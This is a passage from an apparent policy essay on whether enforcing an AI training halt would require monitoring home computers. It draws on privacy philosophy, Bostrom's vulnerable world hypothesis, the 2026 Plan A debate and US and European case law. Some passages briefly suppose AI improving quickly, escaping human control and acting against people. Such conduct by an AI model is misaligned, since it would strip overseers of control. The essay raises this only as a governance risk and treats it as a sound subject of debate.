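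None of this is ready to use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying limits on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years, with serious effort, but that some other AI activities will probably be harder to verify. The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes a successful demonstration of an early guarantee-processor prototype in November 2024, but progress appears to have stalled since then, with no active projects.

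The third part of the tamper-proof chip report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expects that governments could exempt consumer cards. It assumes that AI keeps advancing, so that organisations with more computing power stay ahead of home users and can build defences against whatever those users make. Under a halt, nobody would be advancing. The report expects that if small amounts of computing power did become dangerous, recalling existing consumer cards would be impractical and the world would have to rely on intelligence agencies and police, which is close to what critics of a halt fear.

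### Whether a halt would leave time to build the hardware

On LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, one participant argued that a halt would give engineers time to solve these problems. If it became clear that home computers would be dangerous in a few decades, engineers could spend those decades building machines that protect privacy but refuse to run dangerous code.

Published estimates give this some support. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that meters its own computation, and another four years to deploy it widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Threefold annual progress would take longer than that, about 11 years, to bring a 10^27 FLOP capability within reach of a gaming card. Sixfold progress would take only 6.7 years, which might not leave enough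 time to deploy the hardware.

The new hardware would probably take longer to reach homes than data centres, because people keep old machines, and a card sold before the new hardware existed could still train a model. The argument is therefore strongest if restrictions on research slow algorithmic progress, or if engineers start work on the hardware before the halt begins. "Decades" is a reasonable hope only if methods improve much more slowly than they have recently.

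### Losing control of a computer that nobody watches

If such hardware worked, it would make the third premise false. A home computer could block large training runs without reporting anything to anyone, so the government could enforce the threshold without surveillance. But the owner would still lose a liberty, because someone else would decide what the computer may do. Losing control of a computer is a separate harm from being watched. The owner of a locked computer may have complete privacy but be unable to run a program they wrote themselves, and someone can still run any program they like even if their power company passes on their electricity records.

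How serious this loss is depends on the kind of lock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes fixed rules, which apply to every user equally and predictably, from discretionary powers, which let an authority restrict or shut down a particular user's device. A chip that blocked only large training runs would make no difference to most people, but one that ran only software digitally signed by an authority would be more worrying, because whoever controlled the signatures could also refuse to approve an encrypted messaging program.

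The LessWrong participant who wanted to use the halt to build safer hardware did not think it would be invasive to require expensive AI chips to run only signed code, because phones and games consoles already have this restriction. Nick Tarleton replied that no law requires it on those devices and that people can still buy unrestricted machines. He accepted that the important freedoms would survive if unrestricted general-purpose processors remained readily available.

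That condition might fail in the situation the objection describes. If training methods improved so much that an ordinary processor could train a dangerous model, the lock would have to cover ordinary processors too, and people could no longer buy an unrestricted computer. Manufacturers might avoid some of this by redesigning consumer chips to be bad at training, which would limit the machine without letting anyone control which programs its owner runs.

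## Whether watching everyone's computer could be morally legitimate

If the threshold reached personal computers before anyone had built chips that could enforce it by themselves, the government would have to monitor nearly every home or give up on enforcing it there. Some critics think such monitoring would be wrong even if no official ever abused it. Philosophers have given several distinct reasons for such a view.

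### Privacy, suspicion and domination

In his 1971 essay *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons*, Stanley Benn argued that watching people against their will can wrong them without harming them. People decide what to do partly by considering who can see them. A secret observer deceives them about this, and an open one changes their situation whether they like it or not. If an official secretly copies a man's diary and never shows it to anyone, the man's life may not change, but on Benn's account the official has still failed to respect him as someone who makes his own choices.

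Benn treated this as a presumption, which good enough reasons could outweigh. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) takes a stricter view of rights in general, calling them side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person even when breaking them would produce a better result overall. If privacy is a right of this kind, the government may not read an innocent woman's files just to prevent several burglaries. But Nozick left open whether anyone could override such a right to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", which is roughly what halt advocates expect from a hostile superintelligence.

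Another objection is that the state would be checking people who have given it no reason to. Antony Duff's 2013 article *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* extends the presumption of innocence beyond the courtroom. Duff thought that citizens owe one another a kind of civic trust, and that the state owes it to them too. On this view, an inspector who checks a family's computer without any evidence against them wrongs the family, even if he learns only that the graphics card was idle.

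In *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance* (2014), Katerina Hadjimatheou argued that checking everyone often treats people less like suspects than singling some of them out. Airport security scans every passenger, for example, and few feel accused. But she thought such checks were easiest to justify when they enforce the rules of a particular activity or institution, and that targeted methods usually suit ordinary law enforcement better. Owning a computer is more a part of ordinary home life than a particular activity like flying, so her argument gives less support to monitoring everyone's computer. Monitoring would also single people out, because even an accurate detector would flag many innocent households.

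Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) suggests a third objection. Pettit held that a person is dominated, and therefore unfree, if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Likewise, a government that could open any computer at will would dominate the owners even if no official ever looked. This objection is separate from the question of whether officials would abuse the power, perhaps permanently. Pettit's remedy is to make those in power accountable to the people they govern, through courts, elections and ways to contest decisions, so good enough checks could in principle meet the objection.

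These differences matter when the monitoring is mild. A counter that reported only how much computation a graphics card did each year would reveal so little that Benn's argument hardly applies. Duff's argument has slightly more force, since every household would have to show that it had obeyed the law. Whether Pettit's argument applies depends on who can change the counter. If an official could send an update that made it report much more, then on his view the owner would be dominated from the day it was installed.

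### Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons

A thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) challenges all three arguments. Making an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

He considers what governments might try. They could close physics departments, but some of the excluded students would work out the reason and tell others, and scientists abroad would find the secret independently. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. He thinks extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would eventually destroy many cities. The surviving communities would turn to paid informants, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.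 He calls this the optimistic version, because in the other version law and order collapse.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. States today cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something illegal, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He argues that if anyone could make a weapon that destructive, states would need to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anybody who started preparing to use it.

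He describes a possible system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers look at anything suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output. Encryption would not protect computer users, because the cameras would record what they typed and what appeared on their screens.

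It is hard to insist that nobody may ever be watched in a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Bostrom presumes that even people who are very suspicious of government surveillance would want much more of it if it were necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. Nozick's possible exception for catastrophe seems to apply here. Since everyone owns glass and batteries, checking everyone might also be fairer than singling out some unpopular group. People in that world would already be at the mercy of any neighbour who could build a bomb. Someone who follows Pettit's account of domination would have to compare that with the power of the state, and would probably ask for strict checks on the surveillance instead of refusing it.

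So most people who hold these views probably do not rule out that pervasive surveillance could be justified. But the thought experiment makes surveillance easy to justify by stipulating that the danger is certain, that nothing milder would work and that everybody can see the ruins. Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He says the case against it involves weighty considerations that he mostly leaves aside, but he mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its beliefs and make people afraid to say anything unconventional.

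Bostrom also argues only for the ability to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. Almost everyone disapproves of blowing up a city, but many people think that training a powerful AI would be good. Until that changes, a government that watched homes to prevent such training would be enforcing one side of a dispute. Bostrom's example involving superintelligence is also a race between developers, not people working at home. For dangers that come from the incentives of powerful actors, he recommends global governance and says it is less clear how domestic surveillance would help.

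### Replies to Bostrom

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted the argument's claim that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technological development will continue.

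Bostrom's paper answers the point about motives by arguing that having few would-be destroyers helps much less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many of them a new weapon would need to devastate civilisation, and it might take one or thousands. If the required number is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude over a range of k orders, halving the number of willing destroyers removes only log₁₀(2)/k of the risk. That is 10 percent if the range covers three orders of magnitude and 5 percent if it covers six, which matches Bostrom's estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

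The answer is stronger for AI, because a person could build a dangerous model without wanting to hurt anyone. A hobbyist might believe that her model was safe, or that the world needed it. Bostrom points out that as more people become able to take a step independently, the chance that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty. If millions of people could train a superintelligence at home, the most optimistic of them would decide whether everyone faced the risk.

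The objection about technological development is stronger. Bostrom agrees that people can sometimes avoid a particularly dangerous line of research, but he thinks stopping invention in general would be nearly impossible and a catastrophe in itself. MIRI's draft relies on a narrower ban, on AI research, so that nobody would need to monitor home computers.

Critics have more reason to worry about Bostrom's argument on timing. He says that a surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning before a disaster might be hours or days, for example if a blogger published a way to turn a laboratory's results into a weapon. A state might therefore have to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would carry a risk even if nobody intended to activate it. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory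 cameras in every home that came on only with a warrant. Sanchez wrote that officials might respect the law for many years, but that the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

Pettit's idea of domination explains what would be wrong with those cameras even when they were all off. As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates, and releasing only the information each decision needs. This could reduce domination considerably if the parties really were independent. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it in practice.

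The case for building a monitoring system in advance is fairly weak for training at home, though. Unless methods improved suddenly, it would probably take years before anyone could train a dangerous model on a gaming graphics card, and people could track progress toward that point. There would be much less warning if somebody released a dangerous model that already ran on home hardware, but a detector for training runs would be little use by then.

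### If the danger is uncertain or the monitoring is poor

Bostrom writes that the strength of the reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. At 1 percent, the reason has a hundredth of the weight it would have if the danger were certain. That may still be a strong reason, because a 1 percent chance of losing 15 percent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people, amounts to 12 million expected deaths.

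The table extends this to monitoring that stops only half of violators. It assumes that AIs trained at home would either all be devastating or all be harmless, that one devastating AI is enough, and that each violator independently has a 50% chance of evading the monitoring.

| Chance that a home-made AI would be devastating | Expected deaths prevented if monitoring stops everyone | If it stops half, with one violator | If it stops half, with ten violators |
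|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 million | 60 million | About 120,000 |
| 1% | 12 million | 6 million | About 12,000 |

Judging by Rahman and Tajdari's tests, a monitoring system could realistically catch about half of the people who disguise their training. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching each of ten violators, the chance of stopping all of them would be one in 1,024, so at least one would almost certainly get through. Everyone would still lose just as much privacy, because the system has to watch as many homes to catch half the violators as to catch all of them.

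Deterrence could improve these numbers. Bostrom thinks it fails against people who want destruction at any cost, but a curious hobbyist might well give up if she had a one-in-two chance of going to prison. If that fear stopped nine of the ten violators, the figures in the last column would match those in the column before it. Poor monitoring would therefore work best against people who were never very determined, and a halt would also have to deal with determined people.

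Someone who judged only by expected deaths might still accept fully effective monitoring when the chance of devastation was one in 10,000, because it would prevent 120,000 expected deaths. This seems too permissive. People can assign a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster to many things, including home chemistry and amateur biology, and the same reasoning would then justify a camera in every kitchen. A rights-based view avoids this because a small chance of many deaths isn't enough to override a right. Its weakness is that nobody has said how likely a catastrophe must be before it does. Two people who both accept Nozick's possible exception could disagree about whether a 10 percent chance is enough without either making a logical mistake.

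The question is even harder when the probability of an AI disaster is unknown. The principle that we should prevent any disaster we cannot rule out does not settle it, because the same principle would forbid pervasive surveillance, which might lead to a tyranny that nobody could remove. People would first have to decide which of the two dangers to treat as the default.

### Naam, Mowshowitz and Buterin on Plan A

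These questions came up in July 2026 in the dispute over Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, listed the plan's main restrictions and wrote that they violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Naam's posts at length and answers them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

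Naam accepted that the plan was well meant and intended to prevent authoritarianism. He still called its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and said the twentieth century had a long history of that sort of thing. He did not think runaway AI was a greater danger than China's oppression of millions of people today, and Mowshowitz quotes him as calling runaway AI "a made up threat". But Naam said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very quickly, escape human control and plausibly act against people. He thought steeply diminishing returns made it improbable that software alone could produce such an acceleration, and he wanted a believable model of how it could. In the meantime he favoured more safety work, including third-party audits.

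Mowshowitz replied that if the threat was invented, nothing else in the argument mattered. He did not endorse Plan A as written, and agreed that adopting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. If it was coming, he thought everyone would probably die by default, and every available solution would sacrifice something people held sacred. He compared the situation to the Covid pandemic, when lockdowns seemed a crazy violation of liberty until the alternative looked worse, even though the chance of dying was in the low single digits. He also doubted that any evidence would satisfy Naam, since in his experience people who ask for such models keep changing what they require. That is unfair as a reply to Naam's argument, because someone can set a demanding standard and mean it. More convincingly, Mowshowitz pointed out that Plan A does not assume the acceleration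 would come from software alone.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described the same crux in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces and endorses. *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reported his remarks on 11 July. Buterin wrote that Plan A's supporters and detractors held incompatible views about how fast AI was progressing and how much it would matter. He thought the detractors' position made complete sense if AI was a normal technology, but none if superintelligence was possible by 2030 and almost guaranteed by 2040. In the second case, he argued, they were overlooking how far superintelligence itself could concentrate power and the possibility that humans would have none left once AI did every task better.

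Buterin said he did not know which of the two worlds he was living in, so he preferred work that would be useful in both, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics. He also suggested that the two sides agree in advance on events that would count as evidence, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. If enough of these happened within a set time, everyone would become more open to a slowdown or pause. Mowshowitz liked the idea in theory but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, because people had already crossed many supposed red lines in AI without stopping.

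### Facts, values and the burden of proof

Much of the quarrel over Plan A seems to be about facts. Naam named evidence that would change his mind, and Mowshowitz named a future in which he would oppose the plan. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, rejected the premise outright, arguing that intelligence is only one bottleneck among many and that supply chains and faulty parts would slow down a superintelligence as they slow down everyone else. If he is right, a halt would prevent little.

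But Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, suggested that people's reactions depend more on whether they mainly fear AI, companies or governments. Mowshowitz thought reactions should depend mostly on whether someone expects superintelligence, though he suspected that people who want to worry about governments choose not to expect it. If he is right, values are influencing people's factual beliefs. Values could also have the opposite effect, since someone who already distrusts AI companies may find forecasts of superintelligence easier to believe.

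Factual disagreements explain less of the dispute once the subject is personal computers. Plan A's main controls apply to chip factories and data centres, so Naam and Mowshowitz were arguing about something much milder than monitoring every home. Scher and colleagues at MIRI fear superintelligence as much as almost anyone, yet they call monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable. Someone could therefore agree with Mowshowitz about the future of AI without supporting the monitoring of homes. They would still have to decide how much privacy, trust and independence to give up for a given reduction in danger, which is a question of values.

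The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz quotes, opposes big sacrifices of property rights without an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post, warns that pursuing perfect safety against risks "real and imagined" will fail and deprive people of their liberty. Scott Alexander puts the burden on the critics, arguing in Astral Codex Ten that AI companies are already gaining an outsized share of power and that anyone who rejects Plan A's remedy must offer an alternative without drawbacks of its own.

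Alexander's demand is reasonable for rules about chip factories, except that an alternative need only be less burdensome than Plan A. It is much less reasonable for monitoring homes. If nobody has a good plan for superintelligence, that is a reason to look harder for one, but it does not improve a detector that misses half of violators. A government that wanted to watch every computer would be asking innocent owners to give something up, so it would owe them evidence that the monitoring could catch nearly everyone who broke the rules and that nothing less intrusive would work. Buterin's triggers could not provide that evidence, because 25 percent unemployment would show that AI had become powerful, but not that anyone could detect a forbidden training run on a home computer.

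## How constitutional and human-rights law would judge such monitoring

Courts often demand evidence like this before they let a government intrude on people's privacy. No court has ruled on a law that monitors home computers for AI training, so any forecast has to rely on cases about other things, such as junkyards, heat cameras and electricity meters. In the United States, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on probable cause. European courts start from a right to privacy and ask whether the government has interfered with that right more than necessary.

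### Why a data centre gets less protection than a home

American officials normally need a warrant to search private property, but the Supreme Court makes an exception for businesses in "closely regulated" industries. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police search that found stolen vehicles in a Brooklyn junkyard, because the state had a substantial interest in regulating junkyards and needed surprise inspections to do it. The inspections also had to be regular and predictable enough to be an "adequate substitute for warrants" (HuffPost, 2015). Anyone who opens a junkyard knows that inspectors will come, and can choose another business.

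The Supreme Court has kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) concerned a rule that made hotels keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could spend six months in jail. The Court struck the rule down because operators had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before handing over the records. It also refused to call hotels closely regulated, since running one poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2015), the Court had put only four industries in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

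A halt could work within these limits. *Patel* did not stop the city from requiring hotels to keep records, and officials may demand such records without probable cause if the owner can object before facing a penalty. Congress could therefore require data centres to log their training runs. It could also declare AI training a closely regulated industry, but judges would have to agree that large training runs are more like mining than hotel-keeping, and no court has decided that. Lower courts can be fairly generous about which industries count as closely regulated. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed warrantless inspections of a massage business in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte*.

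This reasoning doesn't extend to someone who owns a graphics card, because nearly everyone has a computer and owning one doesn't mean entering a trade with known rules.

Even so, American law allows some inspections of homes without suspicion. In Camara v. Municipal Court (1967), the Supreme Court held that a housing inspector needs a warrant if the resident refuses entry. But it let judges issue such warrants for a whole area, without evidence about any particular home. It reasoned that inspectors had no other good way to find dangers like faulty wiring. A government looking for AI training runs in homes could make the same argument. But the Court also relied on the fact that the inspectors were not looking for evidence of crime, which would be harder to claim under a halt.

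### Heat, phones and location records

In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house, saw that part of it was unusually hot, and concluded that the occupant was growing marijuana under powerful lamps. The camera showed no people and could not see through walls, but the Supreme Court still called this a search, because the agents had used a device "not in general public use" to learn something about the home that they could otherwise have learned only by going inside. How hard someone's graphics card is working at night seems to be a similar fact.

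The Court has also protected personal devices outside the home. In Riley v. California (2014), it held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, even though they may search the person's pockets without one. It pointed out that a phone can reveal more than a thorough search of a house.

A government might try to avoid these limits by getting records from companies instead. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose much of their Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily share with a business. The Supreme Court limited that doctrine in Carpenter v. United States (2018), holding that police conduct a search when they obtain days of location records from a phone company.

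The Supreme Court went further on 29 June 2026 in Chatrie v. United States. Police investigating a robbery had used a geofence warrant, which made Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of a Virginia credit union at about the time of the crime. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Google eventually gave them Okello Chatrie's name and about two hours of his location data. The government argued that two hours was too little to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. Five justices rejected both arguments, and a sixth agreed for different reasons that the police had conducted a search. If a government asked chip makers or internet providers for records of what home computers do, it would now find it harder to argue that this was not a search.

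A search can still be lawful, and the Court did not decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in New Orleans had called such warrants "general warrants categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment". General warrants let officials search widely without naming a person or place. Scanning reports from every graphics card would, much like a geofence search, start with everyone's data and no suspect. Whether a warrant for that kind of search can be valid may be the most important question the Court left open for home monitoring.

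### Electricity readings in Naperville

The closest American precedent is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Naperville, an Illinois city that owns its electricity utility, received $11 million in federal money to modernise its grid and began installing smart meters. These recorded each home's consumption every fifteen minutes, whereas the old meters typically gave one total a month, and the city kept the data for up to three years. Residents could not refuse a smart meter. They could ask for one without a wireless transmitter, but it collected the same data and someone had to come and read it.

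A group of residents sued, arguing that the readings showed when people were at home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they owned, because a fridge and a grow light draw power in different patterns. The trial court ruled that they had no valid claim, so the appeals judges had to assume that the residents' factual allegations were true and ask whether the city had broken the law.

The judges held that collecting the readings was a search, because the data was at least as revealing as the heat image in Kyllo and police could use it to look for grow lights in many homes over many years. Naperville argued that residents had shared the information voluntarily by buying electricity. The judges answered that a choice "imposed by fiat is no choice at all", since anyone who wanted power at home had to buy it from the city.

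The city still won because the judges found the search reasonable. Utility staff collected the data, nobody entered the homes, and the city had promised not to give the readings to police without a warrant or court order. There was also little risk of prosecution, since the court knew of no law in Naperville against using too much electricity. The judges weighed this limited intrusion against faster repairs after power cuts, lower labour costs and prices that encourage people to use less electricity at peak times. They warned that their conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for police to get. EFF, a digital-rights group, welcomed the decision as a landmark because it recognised that the Fourth Amendment protects smart-meter data.

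A scheme to detect AI training would lack most of the features that saved Naperville's programme. Its purpose would be to catch people breaking the law, and a long enough training run would be an offence. The detector that Rahman and Tajdari tested takes readings once a second, 900 times as often as Naperville's meters. A government could come closer to the Naperville model by giving a civilian agency only a yearly total of each card's computation and barring police from seeing it without a warrant. To enforce the halt, though, the agency would eventually have to give names to the police.

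The government's interest in enforcing a halt would also be much stronger than an interest in cheaper electricity. In City of Indianapolis v. Edmond (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks police had set up to find drugs, but added that a well-designed roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. Judges who thought superintelligence was close might therefore accept a short period of intensive monitoring. It is less clear that they would accept monitoring that continued for years when no particular attack was expected.

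### Whether a treaty could override these rights

An international agreement could not remove these protections in the United States. In the 1950s an agreement with Britain let American military courts try the families of American servicemen stationed there. Clarice Covert, a civilian, was tried by court-martial, without the jury she would have had at home, and convicted of murdering her husband on an air base in England. In Reid v. Covert (1957), the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. Justice Hugo Black wrote, in an opinion three other justices joined, that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress or the president from the limits in the Constitution, because otherwise the president and Senate could override the Bill of Rights by treaty.

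The Chemical Weapons Convention has already dealt with this problem. It lets a country take its constitutional rules on searches into account when it gives inspectors access, and American law provides for warrants when a site's owner refuses entry. A treaty to halt AI could use the same approach for data centres. If it required every country to monitor homes, the US Constitution might prevent the United States from complying, and other governments could treat that as a breach. Negotiators therefore have a practical reason to keep home monitoring out of the treaty, even if they don't care about privacy.

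### Computers and mass surveillance in European law

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has come closest to ruling on software that reports from personal computers. In 2008 it struck down a law that allowed North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence agency to secretly break into computers over the internet. The judges recognised a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. Confidentiality protects the data on a computer, while integrity protects the computer itself from outsiders who could use its functions or alter its contents, because anyone with that access has passed the main obstacle to spying on the owner. Compulsory software that the owner cannot control could violate this right even if it sent only temperature readings.

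The right has limits. Officials may secretly enter a computer to protect life, liberty or public goods on which the state or human existence depends. Preventing a hostile superintelligence would plausibly qualify. But officials normally need a court order and facts that point to a danger in the particular case, and they would have no such facts about an ordinary household. The right also doesn't cover simple devices that hold little personal information, so a sealed counter that could record nothing but its count might raise fewer problems. Judges might also be more lenient towards software that everyone knows about, since the 2008 case concerned secret access.

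The European Court of Human Rights is more willing to accept surveillance without individual suspicion. In Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom (2021), it considered a British programme that intercepted international communications in bulk, and gave governments considerable freedom to decide whether national security required such a programme. Britain lost because its safeguards were inadequate. A minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants, and the applications did not have to describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. A government that wanted to monitor graphics cards would probably rely on this judgment and promise better safeguards.

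Podchasov v. Russia (2024) would help opponents of such monitoring. Russian security services had ordered the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it could not do this without weakening encryption for everyone. The European Court of Human Rights held that a legal duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate, because it would affect all users to reach a few. Reporting software would also change millions of people's devices to find a handful of violators. But it need not expose their messages, so the comparison is strongest if the software creates a way into the computer that officials or criminals could later exploit.

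Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, home and correspondence. The committee that monitors the treaty treats unreasonable interference as arbitrary even when a national law permits it. Article 17 would do little to restrain the United States and China, the two countries that would lead MIRI's agreement. The United States ratified the covenant but declared that people cannot enforce it directly in American courts, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

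Governments can also suspend these privacy rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. A real danger of human extinction would seem to qualify. A halt might last for decades, but that would not necessarily rule out an emergency, since the European Court of Human Rights has accepted that emergencies can last for many years.

### A proportionality test for reporting software

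European and international courts often judge an intrusion by its proportionality. They ask whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. They could apply this test to a government requirement that every graphics card run software that sends its power use, temperature and memory use to a public authority once a second.

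Courts would have little difficulty with the aim of such monitoring, because preventing a catastrophe is legitimate. Judges could accept that a government may try to prevent superintelligence without deciding how likely it is.

Whether the software would help depends on when the government introduced it. Monitoring individual machines today would achieve almost nothing, because one gaming card would need more than a century to reach MIRI's limit. The readings might, however, help find a group that had pooled a few hundred cards. The software would be more useful if methods improved until one card could train a dangerous model. Rahman and Tajdari's detector was much less reliable when people disguised their training. Courts usually accept a measure that works only partly, but they might not accept this one if a determined violator could buy an older card and send false readings.

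The government would have more trouble showing that nothing less intrusive would work. While dangerous training still needs thousands of chips, inspectors can watch data centres and large chip sales, so monitoring every home would almost certainly fail this test. Once that changes, the government would have to explain why it had not chosen a yearly counter, or chips that block large training runs without reporting anything. A judge could reject those options if they didn't exist yet or were easy to evade. Chips that block training would also take some control away from owners, so the judge would have to decide whether that was worse than being watched.

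If no milder measure would work, the judge would have to weigh the benefit against the harm. The authority might have to investigate millions of innocent households, and the monitoring would reveal when people used their computers even if they were never flagged. The benefit would depend on how likely a home-trained model was to cause a catastrophe and how much the software reduced that chance. Independent approval, quick deletion of data and an expiry date would make the scheme easier to defend, but would not make the detector more accurate.

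The software would therefore probably fail this test too, unless the detector became much better or the judges thought a catastrophe was likely and close. This prediction is uncertain because courts often defer to governments on national security and much of the evidence might be secret. Critics of a halt now have strong legal arguments against monitoring home computers, but judges might not accept those arguments in a crisis.

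### Legal objections to a moratorium on data centres

Some objections apply even if nobody monitors homes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not.

John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* that no federal or state agency has clear authority to impose such a moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, is supposed to protect competition but would be telling companies to stop competing. He also saw a good but untested argument that the First Amendment, which protects receiving information as well as speaking, gives companies a right to train models on lawfully obtained data.

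Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, found that neither the president's emergency powers nor the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration had used to make developers share safety results, clearly authorizes an AI pause. Congress would probably have to pass a new law. He also cited rulings from the encryption disputes that began in the 1990s, in which lower courts treated software code as speech, though the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

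The missing authority is a serious problem for a president or agency acting alone, but an agreement like MIRI's would need new legislation anyway, and Congress could include the authority in it. The free-speech argument would probably not defeat a cap on training compute. A limit in FLOP applies regardless of the data's content, and American courts tend to uphold such limits if they serve an important purpose and do not burden speech much more than necessary. A ban on publishing research would be harder to defend.

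Villasenor also argued that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get and have countless lawful uses. This seems too pessimistic about large data centres, which need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but it is closer to the truth for a single home computer. He asked whether a moratorium would also cover research that made it possible to build powerful AI with less training.

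### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators have tried to limit such rules in advance. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows the government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The term covers almost anything that processes information, from hardware to algorithms and cryptography.

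The act defines a compelling interest as an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that cannot be achieved by less restrictive means. It gives four examples: requiring risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls, addressing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances from data centres. The examples do not include preventing an AI catastrophe, but the list is open-ended. The preamble mentions technology leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety.

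Supporters sometimes describe the act as stricter on companies than it is. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* says it requires a way to shut AI systems down and an annual risk review. The enacted text requires neither, only a written risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

The Montana act would offer little protection against a national halt. It binds only the state and its local governments, and it does not override federal law. It also protects only lawful uses, and a large training run would no longer be lawful if Congress banned it. It is also unclear whether monitoring counts as a restriction, since people can still use a monitored computer as they like. A court might treat compulsory reporting software as a condition on using the computer, and the act does cover such conditions, but a chip that blocked certain programs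 would violate it more obviously.

A New Hampshire bill might have dealt with monitoring better than Montana's act, which bases the right to compute on property and free expression. The bill's text, published in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), derives that right partly from the state's constitutional right to privacy. But the bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

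Other states have considered similar measures. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) lists a proposed amendment to New Hampshire's constitution and an Idaho bill against AI-specific regulation. The Mackinac Center reported that by early 2026 Ohio's bill had received four committee hearings and South Carolina's had gone to committee. ALEC, a conservative network of state lawmakers, has a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, that legislators elsewhere can copy. Gizmodo was more suspicious in *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*, noting that the bills were appearing just as large companies raced to build data centres.

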